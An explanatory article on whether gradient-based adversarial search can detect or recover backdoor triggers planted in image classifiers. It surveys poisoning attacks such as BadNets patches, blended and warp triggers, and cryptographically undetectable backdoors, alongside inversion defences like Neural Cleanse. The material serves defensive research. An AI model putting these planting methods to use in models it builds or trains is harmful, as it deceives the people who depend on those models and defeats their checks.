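# Can the methods that find adversarial examples also find backdoor triggers in image models?

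## The two search problems

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class it can name, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well, but people can make them fail on purpose. An attacker can often change the answer by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. An attacker who can interfere with training can also install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an image carries a trigger, such as a yellow square stuck on a stop sign. The model works normally on other images.

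Researchers search for adversarial examples and for triggers in much the same way. They compute how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's output, change the pixels accordingly, and repeat. Methods for finding adversarial examples are mature and easy to run, so they would be useful for checking a model from an untrusted source if they could also find triggers. How well they can do this depends on how the two searches differ and on what counts as finding a trigger.

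### The loss and its gradient

A network takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list x of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. It turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write Z(x) for the logits and F(x) for the probabilities.

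A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from a desired label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a desired class t is L(x, t) = −log F(x)ₜ. The loss is about 4.6 if the network gives class t a probability of 0.01, and about 0.01 if the probability is 0.99.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, t), which has one entry for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. Slightly darkening a pixel where the entry is positive, or brightening it where the entry is negative, lowers the loss. A single backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 entries, which makes the search practical. However, the gradient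 describes only the effect of tiny changes to the current image and gives no direct information about the loss at very different pixel values.

### Changing one image

Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out adversarial examples. In the targeted version of the problem, the attacker has an image x, picks a wrong class t, and looks for a change δ:

minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

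The number ε limits how much the attacker can change the image. The other condition keeps the result a valid image, and *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) combines both conditions into one set of permitted changes.

The size ‖δ‖ can mean several things. The general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2 it gives L2, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. With p = 1 it gives L1, the sum of all the changes regardless of sign. As p grows without limit, only the largest single change counts, and that is L∞. The L0 measure, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels that changed at all. A small calculation shows how much hangs on the choice. Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and compare a faint change everywhere with a white square in a black corner:

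| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| A 4 × 4 black corner turns white | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The white square exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.1, so no search that stays within that budget can return it. Under L0 or L1, however, the square is the much smaller of the two changes.

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction that the signs of the gradient indicate. PGD takes many smaller steps:

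xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back inside the permitted set. For an L∞ budget, Π clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. The untargeted version replaces t with the true class and the minus sign with a plus, so that it moves the prediction away from the true class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of that kind.

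Mądry and colleagues restarted untargeted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at nearly the same loss every time, yet the end points were about as far apart as random points would be, in directions almost at right angles to each other. A single image therefore has many adversarial changes that work about equally well, and the one PGD finds depends on where it starts. An attacker can use any of them. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge that there might be isolated, much higher loss peaks that gradient methods would have trouble finding. A planted trigger (the pattern or transformation that someone actually used to install a backdoor) could well be one of these peaks.

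Carlini and Wagner built their own attack to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ , −κ )

The term after c compares the logit of class t with that of its strongest rival, and it drops below zero once t leads. A larger κ requires a larger lead. A binary search sets c, which balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. The attack succeeded on every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" also presents an L0 version, which is relevant here because L0 counts changed pixels and a patch changes few of them. The L0 count has no usable gradient, so this version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose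 change contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. This leaves a small set of changed pixels, which need not be adjacent.

Two further kinds of attack work across many images rather than just one, and neither needs a backdoor. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations, each of which is a single faint change, computed over a collection of images, that causes misclassification on most images it is added to. In 2017 Brown and colleagues presented the adversarial patch, a small sticker that is easy to see. They optimised it over many images and over random positions, sizes and angles, until adding it to a scene made the classifier more likely to predict a class they had chosen.

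### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who hires a contractor to train a network. The contractor copies some of the training images, stamps a trigger on the copies, gives them a label he chooses, and trains the network on the copies and the originals together. On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the original images. They used the single pixel to try all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the triggered images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The customer would naturally check accuracy on held-out images, but this would not reveal the backdoor.

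BadNets also put backdoors in a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each trigger made the detector label more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. These are patch triggers, which replace a small, connected region of the image.

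A trigger can cover the whole image instead of a small patch. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack now usually called Blend, which lays a second picture k faintly over an image x to give α·k + (1 − α)·x. The strength α can differ between training and use. In one test, Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned faces to a training set of around 600,000, with a cartoon of Hello Kitty mixed in at a strength of 2%. When they later mixed the cartoon into test faces at 20%, the model put 83% of them in the target class, the label the backdoor is designed to produce. At 10%, it put 37% there. So even when the picture is fixed, the strength that works best in use can differ from the strength used in training.

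Nguyen and Tran moved further from the patch with two attacks. Their Input-Aware attack, from 2020, uses a second network to generate a pattern for each image, and training discourages the classifier from responding to a pattern generated for a different image. WaNet, from 2021, slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern, and that particular warp is the trigger.

Gu and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas someone deliberately puts a backdoor into a model. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because a network's purpose is to recognise properties of an image and act on them. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) reports an experiment that supports this view. The researchers placed a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from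 the target class and correctly labelled, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from PGD examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0.1% to 18.4%. It also raised the sticker's attack success rate, the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the sticker is added, from 3.9% to 65.4%. The researchers attribute this to the network relying less on faint pixel patterns and more on visible features, such as the sticker. A model can therefore become harder to attack with PGD and easier to backdoor at the same time. The result leaves open whether PGD could find the sticker in a backdoored model.

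### Searching a model for a trigger

Trigger inversion is the search of a trained model for an input change that acts as a trigger. Let T be a transformation of images, let x₁ to xₙ be clean images, and let t be a suspected target class. The search is then:

for each class t, minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(T(xᵢ), t) + λ · size(T) over T in some chosen family

The sum runs over images that do not already belong to class t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small transformations. The unknown is now a rule for changing any image, rather than a change to one image. If the rule is "add δ", this is the search for a targeted universal perturbation. If the rule is "overwrite this region with that pattern", the search is for a patch and must find both the region and the pattern. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) used a mask and a pattern for this.

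The choice of family matters because most triggers do not add the same δ to every image. Pasting a yellow square onto a red sign changes the pixel values differently than pasting it onto a white wall. A warp moves the existing image content, so no fixed δ reproduces it. An Input-Aware trigger differs between images, so it falls outside any family that applies the same pattern to all of them. The searcher has to choose a family before starting, usually without knowing what kind of attack took place, or whether one did.

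Not knowing the target class is easier to deal with, because one can try every class, though this takes time. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all, before they found a faster method. The formula also assumes a single target class t. One of the MNIST backdoors that Gu and colleagues planted made the model label each digit as the next one up, so the target depended on the image. Others each affected only one digit. A search that averages over all images can miss both kinds.

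Even if the model has no backdoor, the formula still has a minimum, so the search will return a candidate trigger for every class. Someone must then decide whether any of these candidates is evidence of a backdoor.

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Images the change must work on | One | Many, including images the searcher does not have |
| Target class | The attacker chooses it | Unknown |
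| Does a solution exist? | In practice almost always, for ordinarily trained networks | Only if someone planted a backdoor |
| Typical form | Dense and faint | Sparse and strong for a patch; faint or geometric for other kinds |
| Will any solution do? | Yes | It depends on the searcher's goal |

The columns describe typical cases, and the two categories overlap. Universal perturbations and adversarial patches work across images in models that nobody tampered with, so Wang and colleagues oversimplify when they say that an adversarial change works only on its own image while a trigger works on arbitrary images. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish the attacks by timing. A backdoor attack acts during training and again during use, while an evasion attack (the kind that produces adversarial examples) acts only during use. This distinction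 is cleaner, but a defender who has only the finished model cannot observe whether its training was attacked. In practice, the defender finds a pattern that sends many images to one class and must work out whether someone put it there.

### Three things a search might achieve

Detection means deciding correctly whether a model has a backdoor. Functional recovery means finding a pattern that activates the backdoor, whatever it looks like. Faithful recovery means finding the planted trigger itself, including its shape, content and position.

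Wang and colleagues' results show why recovery needs two definitions. In an MNIST model backdoored with a 16-pixel white square in the corner, their search returned a pattern in the same corner with a few pixels missing. They also examined a face recogniser that another group had backdoored with the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons in the network. The planted trigger was a square in the bottom right corner, and its mask had an L1 norm of 3,481. The search returned a different-looking pattern in another part of the image, with a mask norm of 311. Like every pattern they recovered, it had an attack success rate above 97.5%. The search had found an alternative trigger, which counts as functional recovery but not as faithful recovery.

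A high success rate does not quite establish functional recovery either, because a universal perturbation could achieve one without involving the backdoor. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the neurons that responded most strongly to the planted trigger. In the same face recogniser, the average activation of those neurons was 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered pattern and 17.1 with the planted trigger. So the recovered pattern seems to work through the backdoor, though it activates those neurons only about half as strongly as the planted trigger does.

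Detection does not always coincide with either kind of recovery. A class that takes an unusually small change to reach is grounds for suspicion even if the change looks nothing like the planted trigger. A search can also find a highly effective pattern in a clean model, one trained without a planted backdoor, so treating effectiveness as proof of a backdoor would raise a false alarm. Small patterns of this kind, called natural triggers, do occur. Wang and colleagues' method identified the right class in the 1,283-class face recogniser but also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

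Which goal matters depends on what the defender wants to do. Someone deciding whether to install a model mainly needs detection. Someone who wants to train the backdoor away may need only functional recovery. Recognising the attacker's sticker on a real road sign, or describing what the attacker did, requires faithful recovery. The claim that adversarial methods "find backdoors" can be true for one goal and false for another, so the evidence has to be sorted by goal before it is combined.

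The defender has the finished model, including the weights needed to compute the gradient, and a few correctly labelled clean images. Wang and colleagues assume much the same, although they ran the search on the full training set in their experiments; they report that test images worked about as well. The defender has no poisoned training images or examples of the trigger in use, and does not know the target class.

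## How gradient search behaves when the trigger is a small hidden patch

A gradient search for a trigger starts from images that contain no trigger and changes them in small steps. It can succeed only if some of the early steps raise the score of the target class. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the loss may have isolated peaks that such a search would miss, and a small patch trigger can create one. Whether it does depends largely on how the network responds to a faint or incomplete copy of the trigger.

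### A detector with nine inputs

The following example is an illustration, not a network that anyone trained. Take a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The trigger is a 3 × 3 checkerboard in one fixed place, with white corners and a white centre, so five of its pixels are on and four are off. A single unit in the network detects it by computing

z = (sum of the five "on" pixels) − (sum of the four "off" pixels)

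and then outputs ReLU(z − τ), which equals z − τ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The number τ is the unit's threshold, and a larger output means a higher score for the target class. The full trigger gives z = 5, the highest value possible. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, gives z = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

Something like this unit occurs in practice. Gu and colleagues found that their backdoored MNIST model had learned filters dedicated to recognising the trigger. They saw no such filters in their traffic-sign models, but found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

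With τ = 4, PGD cannot move from the grey image. The unit outputs 0 there and still does after any slight change to the pixels, so its gradient is zero at every pixel and PGD has no direction to follow. Even with the right direction, PGD could not reach the threshold under an L∞ limit of 8/255, which is common in research on adversarial examples. The best possible change brightens each "on" pixel and darkens each "off" pixel by 8/255, which raises z by about 0.28, to 0.78. Reaching 4 would require changing each of the nine pixels by 3.5/9, or about 0.39. The two obstacles are independent. A limit of 0.5 allows the complete trigger, but PGD starting from grey still does not move.

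With τ = 0, the same search increases the output from the first step. The output on grey is now 0.5, and the gradient is +1 at the "on" pixels, −1 at the "off" pixels and 0 everywhere else. These signs match the trigger, so every step moves all nine pixels toward their trigger values, and the search ends at the exact checkerboard if the limit allows it.

The alternative is to try patterns blindly. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and nine black-or-white pixels can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, which makes 460,800 candidates. A searcher could test them all on a small network, but for a 5 × 5 patch in a 224 × 224 image the count is about 1.6 trillion. Exhaustive search is unnecessary if partial matches count. At τ = 0, the searcher could change one pixel at a time and learn from 1,024 tests which nine pixels matter and in which direction. The gradient gives the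 same information in one backward pass, but at τ = 4 all 1,024 tests would return zero.

Intermediate thresholds give intermediate results. Call the distance of a pixel from its value in the trigger its error. Then z is 5 minus the sum of the nine errors, and the unit is active when that sum is below 5 − τ. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the space of patterns activates the unit:

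| Threshold τ | Black-and-white patterns that activate it, of 512 | Random grey patterns that activate it | L2 distance from the full trigger to the nearest inactive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 362,880 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 721 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 46 | 1 in 24 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 256 | 72 in 100 | 1.67 |

A search that starts from random pixel values gets a gradient from the unit only if the starting pattern already activates the unit. At τ = 2, a few dozen restarts will probably be enough. At τ = 4, random grey starts almost never work. Random black-and-white starts work more often, 1 time in 512, but only by guessing the exact trigger.

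Using many images can help if the search adds the same δ to each one, because an image whose own pixels happen to resemble the checkerboard may already push the unit past its threshold and supply a gradient. It doesn't help if the search pastes a solid pattern over the area, because the nine pixels are then identical in every image and the unit is active on all of them or none.

The table also shows that a low threshold makes functional recovery easy but faithful recovery harder, because many patterns activate the backdoor. The gradient at τ = 0 points to the exact trigger, but once the network gives the target class a probability near 1, the loss is almost zero and correcting the remaining pixels barely reduces it.

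### The norm and the size of the detector

Now compare the patch detector with one that covers the whole image, giving a weight of +1 to half of the 1,024 pixels and −1 to the other half. The most that a change of size ε can add to z depends on the norm that measures the change. As long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1, the figures are:

| Norm with limit ε | Largest rise, 9-pixel detector | Largest rise, 1,024-pixel detector |
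|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 9ε | 1,024ε |
| L2 | 3ε | 32ε |
| L1 | ε | ε |

An L∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to ε, so the rise in z grows with the number of pixels the detector reads. An L1 limit caps the total change across the whole image, and the cap stays the same however many pixels the detector reads. With ε = 8/255 under L∞, z rises by 0.28 in the patch detector and by about 32 in the large one.

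The 32 is a little misleading on its own, because the large detector also has a larger range. Its full trigger gives z = 512, and a change of 8/255 per pixel moves both detectors the same 6% of the way from grey to the full trigger. The detectors differ in how high the threshold must be to keep them inactive on clean images. Suppose the pixels of clean images vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then z has a standard deviation of 0.75 in the patch detector and only 8 in the large one, because random variation grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If each threshold is four standard deviations above the average for clean images, the patch detector's threshold is 3.5, and reaching it from grey takes a change of 0.33 per pixel. The large detector's threshold is 32, which a change of 8/255 per pixel just reaches. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs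 resemble each other, so the exact figures would differ, but faint changes can add up to the threshold over a large area and not over nine pixels.

This matters even when the trigger's gradient is not hidden, because many other changes to the image can also raise a real network's score for the target class. Suppose that each of the 1,015 pixels outside the patch also affects the score, with a weight of only 0.05. Changing all of them by 8/255 adds 1.59, while the same change to the nine trigger pixels adds 0.28 at τ = 0. PGD can therefore raise the score more than five times as much through ordinary pixels as through the trigger. Raising the L∞ limit until the trigger fits does not help, because the limit rises for all the other pixels too.

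The L1 and L0 norms suit a patch better because they favor changes concentrated in a few pixels, but they do not solve the zero-gradient problem. If the backdoor's detector is inactive, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack may well discard the trigger's pixels early, since it drops the pixels that contribute least. Neither norm requires the changed pixels to be adjacent. A searcher can impose this with an explicit mask, but must then find the mask and the pattern together, and each affects the other's gradient.

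### Whether the place matters

The unit in the example responds in only one place. In most image networks, though, the early layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small filter at every position and produce a map of responses. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring responses by keeping the largest or taking the average. If the network learns a filter for the checkerboard and the final layers use only the largest response in the map, the trigger works anywhere in the image. The blind search then has to cover 512 candidates instead of 460,800.

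The search is also more likely to start from an image that already activates the detector. A random black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels contains any given 3 × 3 pattern 900/512, or about 1.8, times on average, so even the strict detector with τ = 4 would often be active somewhere. When a network keeps only the largest response, the gradient flows back only to the position that produced it. The search then improves the pattern there, which need not be where the attacker put the trigger. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues recovered a working pattern for the face recogniser in a different part of the image from the planted trigger.

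Convolution makes it possible for a trigger to work away from its original position, but does not guarantee it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted a 3 × 3 black-and-grey trigger in the bottom right corner of images from CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The trigger had an attack success rate of 100% in its original position. When they moved it by two or three pixels, the rate fell below 50%. Flipping the whole triggered image from left to right cut the rate to about 1% in both networks they tested. The output of the later layers evidently depended on the trigger's position. Placing the trigger in a corner might encourage this, because convolutional layers usually pad the edges of the image with zeros, which filters near the border can detect. Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

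A tolerance of two or three pixels is tight for a search. Only 9 of the 900 possible positions lie within two pixels of that corner in each direction, so a pattern pasted at random would land in one of them 1% of the time. Moving the correct checkerboard towards its place doesn't steadily improve the score either. In the example, on a grey background, the full trigger gives z = 5. Shifted sideways by one pixel, it gives −2.5, the lowest score of any sideways shift, because the white squares now fall where the black ones should be. Shifted by two pixels it gives 2, and by three or more it gives 0.5, the same as plain grey.

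Training the model with the trigger in varied positions can remove the difficulty of not knowing where the trigger belongs. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) stamped their triggers at random positions during training, and the triggers then succeeded at random positions 98.7% of the time on average. How much the unknown position hinders a search therefore depends on the attacker's choices, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

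### How close a match real backdoors need

The example doesn't fix a value for τ, so it doesn't show how tolerant real backdoors are. There is reason to expect some tolerance, because training on complete triggers and clean images doesn't teach the network to reject half a checkerboard if half-checkerboards are rare in clean images.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, measured the tolerance directly. Their trigger effective radius starts from a triggered image and asks for the smallest change, within the area that the trigger covers, that alters the network's prediction. The average over a set of images is the radius of the backdoor. The related change rate describes how quickly the network's output changes near a triggered image. In their analysis it is a local Lipschitz constant, the largest value of

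‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for pairs of inputs x₁ and x₂ close to the triggered image, where f is the network's output.

The last column of the threshold table is the effective radius of the example if the prediction changes when the unit becomes inactive. Suppose the units with τ = 4 and τ = 0 must both output 1 on the full trigger, which means dividing the second unit's output by 5. The first rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.33 and the second over a distance of 1.67, so the first is five times as steep. In general, a low change rate guarantees a wide radius, because a confident prediction cannot disappear over a short distance if the output changes slowly. However, the output can be steep at one nearby point without the radius being small. Zhu and colleagues mostly treat a high rate and a small radius as the same condition.

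They give two reasons why the radius of the region where the backdoor responds should affect trigger inversion. With a small radius, a search needs more random starts before one leads towards the trigger. It also needs shorter steps near the trigger, because a long step can jump over the whole region. Shorter steps make the search slower and more likely to settle somewhere else. Their proof that a wider region is easier to reach covers only a piecewise-linear loss with a single variable, so for images the claim depends mostly on the measurements.

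Backdoors are generally harder to invert when a small change is enough to break their trigger. For ten kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used an optimiser to find the smallest such change, whose size is the trigger's radius. They also trained ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack and ran Neural Cleanse, the search by Wang and colleagues, on them. They scored detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so chance is 50%. Attacks with a wider radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in AUC between attacks (r² = 0.60).

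That is a fairly strong relationship for ten data points, but the ten attacks differ in more than radius. They include patches, blended pictures and WaNet's warp, and Neural Cleanse was designed for patches, so some of the correlation could come from the type of trigger. AUC also measures only detection, so the result does not show that the search found the planted trigger in the models it flagged.

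Zhu and colleagues also compared the radius with a baseline: how much they had to change the same area of a clean image before the network changed its prediction. In all ten attacks, breaking the trigger took a change at least 1.97 times as large.

Experiments that vary the trigger's strength support the same conclusion. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports training models with fainter triggers and then testing them with the fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time, the fully visible one worked essentially every time. Li and colleagues changed the brightness of the grey pixels in their corner trigger without moving it. Making the pixels brighter than in training did not reduce the success rate, but darkening them reduced it sharply. A unit that adds up pixels and compares the sum with a threshold would behave this way, since brighter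 "on" pixels raise z and darker ones lower it. The sharp fall suggests that the threshold was not very low in their models.

A backdoor can tolerate considerable noise in the trigger's pixels and still fail when the trigger moves slightly, because a small movement changes the pixel values a lot. Shifting the checkerboard by one pixel on a grey background changes the nine pixels under the detector by an L2 distance of 2.6, well outside the radius of 1.67 for the most tolerant unit in the table. Li and colleagues' results on position are therefore compatible with a wide radius.

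*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) added random noise to make 250 copies of each image and measured how much the predicted labels varied among them. Predictions were more stable around triggered images than around clean ones, contrary to the intuition that triggered images lie close to their original class and a little noise should push them back. The effect was stronger for more successful backdoors, with a correlation of −0.77 between variability and backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence about partial matches than the effective radius, because the noise covered the whole image and stable predictions could mean that the network ignores everything except the trigger. Grosse and colleagues had also stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks at around 60% accuracy on clean images, which probably made the clean predictions less stable. Patterns that Neural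 Cleanse generated showed the same stability, even when they came from clean models, so stability does not show that a pattern was planted.

Qiao and colleagues ran the closest real experiment to the worked example. They also used 3 × 3 black-and-white triggers on CIFAR-10, and reduced the 512 patterns to 51 by treating rotated, flipped and colour-inverted versions as the same. When they repeated the search on one backdoored model from different random starts, it returned different patterns, which formed a continuous set in the space of possible triggers. Many of these patterns had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger, and some looked little like it. The gradient was far from zero, and it led the search to functional recovery without faithful recovery, as a low threshold would suggest. The task was easier than the one a defender usually faces, because Qiao and colleagues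 gave the search the trigger's size and had placed the trigger randomly during training, so the search did not have to find a particular position.

The experiments suggest that strict detectors like the one with τ = 4 are unusual among the common attacks, although they do not establish how any particular backdoor will behave. *Lilith* (2026), a paper on backdoors whose triggers differ between training and use, also describes it as established that a backdoor can activate without an exact copy of its trigger, but says researchers do not yet understand well when it will respond to patterns further from those used in training.

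### Where the example breaks down

A single unit that adds and subtracts pixels is simpler than a real detector in ways that affect the search. Swapping black and white in its checkerboard gives z = −4, the lowest possible value, so the unit is inactive at every threshold in the table. But Qiao and colleagues found that a network with a checkerboard backdoor also responded to the inverted pattern and to some patterns between the two. The network may have learned to respond to alternating light and dark squares, regardless of which were light. Real detectors use several layers and many units, which can have different thresholds. Half a trigger may activate some of these units and provide a gradient even if the final detector is inactive.

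The zero gradient in the example is also the gradient of one unit, not of a whole network's loss. When the backdoor's detector is inactive, the rest of the network still connects the pixels to the target class, so the loss gradient in a real model will rarely be zero. PGD will follow the ordinary features and usually return an adversarial example that works. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that the search came close to the trigger. How often PGD succeeds on models with patch backdoors has to be measured.

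## What can be proved about finding triggers

Experiments measure how often a search succeeds on the models tested. Proofs address whether a method can work on every model, and most known results are unfavourable to the defender. But these results concern different tasks, and a defender may be able to detect that a network has a backdoor, or recognise the trigger in a given image, without being able to find the trigger by searching.

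### The form of the question

A proposed adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it once and looking at the label. Problems with quickly checkable solutions form a class called NP. Finding a solution to such a problem can still be very hard.

A proposed trigger has to work on many images, which makes it harder to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a formal version of the patch problem. The searcher has a network built from ReLU units, a fixed region of the image, a finite list of allowed pixel values, a set A of images and a class t, and must decide whether

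there is a patch τ such that, for every x in A, the network assigns class t to x with τ pasted over the region.

Verifying a patch requires ruling out every image in A on which it might fail, and looking for such an image is itself an adversarial search. The paper proves that the problem is complete for the class Σ₂P, so it is as hard as any problem that asks whether something exists that works in every case. Complexity theorists generally believe that Σ₂P-complete problems are harder than those in NP.

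| Question | Form | How to check a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this image have an adversarial example? | ∃δ | Run the network once |
| Does any patch turn every image in A to class t? | ∃τ ∀x | Rule out every image on which the patch fails |
| Does any patch turn these 1,000 images to class t? | ∃τ | Run the network 1,000 times |

Trigger inversion roughly addresses the question in the last row, since it averages the loss over a sample of images. A patch that works on 990 of 1,000 fresh images almost certainly works on most similar images, and a defender rarely needs more than that. The Σ₂P result therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to prove that a model has no perfect trigger. Not knowing the patch's position adds little computational complexity, because the defender could check each possible position separately.

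Finding triggers is still hard with a clean model for comparison. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network differs from a given reference function on at least one input. It also describes backdoors that gradient methods will miss with high probability, for the same reason that PGD could not move from grey in the nine-pixel example.

This kind of hardness describes how the work grows with problem size in the worst case, so a small problem can still be easy enough to solve. In the nine-pixel example, a defender could test all 460,800 candidates, however the network processes them.

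### Triggers hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can produce hard cases on purpose. The attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which can be used to change any input slightly so that the model labels it differently. Their two main theorems give the attacker different protections.

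The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to the output of any training procedure, and no efficient algorithm that merely queries the model can distinguish it from the original. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.) More importantly for finding triggers, even someone who holds all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This limit applies to PGD, Neural Cleanse and any efficient search invented later. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the mechanism in the weights, so a defender who inspects the network may well notice the backdoor even though finding an input that triggers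 it is infeasible.

The white-box theorem also rules out detection, even by a defender who has the weights and the training data. It relies on a stronger assumption, that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and it covers a much narrower kind of model. The network has one hidden layer of cosine units with randomly drawn weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

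In the cosine network, the trigger is a single fixed change that the attacker adds to any input, so it is a universal perturbation. It is also sparse, altering about d^ε of the d numbers in an input, where ε can be any small positive constant. It resembles a patch in size, but the theorem does not guarantee that the altered numbers are adjacent.

An undetectable backdoor may give the attacker who holds its key no special power. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, dispute this for the lattice-based construction. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker. A defender could therefore find excellent adversarial examples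 in such a model without learning anything about whether it had been tampered with.

Neither theorem covers a fixed patch. The black-box construction needs a different change for each image, and seeing some triggered images does not help anyone make new ones, whereas anyone who sees a sticker can copy it. The same idea can still be applied to a fixed patch, though the following example is only an illustration and not a published theorem. The attacker picks a random 5 × 5 colour patch, applies a one-way function to its pixels and stores only the result in the network. The network applies the same function to that region of every image and outputs t when the results match. Working out an activating patch from the weights would mean inverting the function. With eight bits per colour value, the patch contains 600 bits, far too many for exhaustive search. A 3 × 3 black-and-white patch contains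 only nine bits, so anyone could find it by trying all 512 possibilities, whatever function the attacker used.

This also limits what ordinary robustness tests can show. If a training procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an attacker could deliver a model in which every input has one, but no efficient algorithm could find any of them without the key. PGD would fail on every image, but that would not show that the model was safe.

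A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), tries to extend white-box undetectability, under the same definition, to a broader and more realistic class of models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that someone reading the code learns almost nothing beyond how the program behaves. They consider the method far from practical, and it requires even honestly trained models to contain scrambled circuits.

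Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, the first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n inputs to m values, and the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The distributions of honest and backdoored models then differ by at most about √(m/n) in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. When m is much smaller than n, no test can reliably tell the models apart, even with unlimited computing power.

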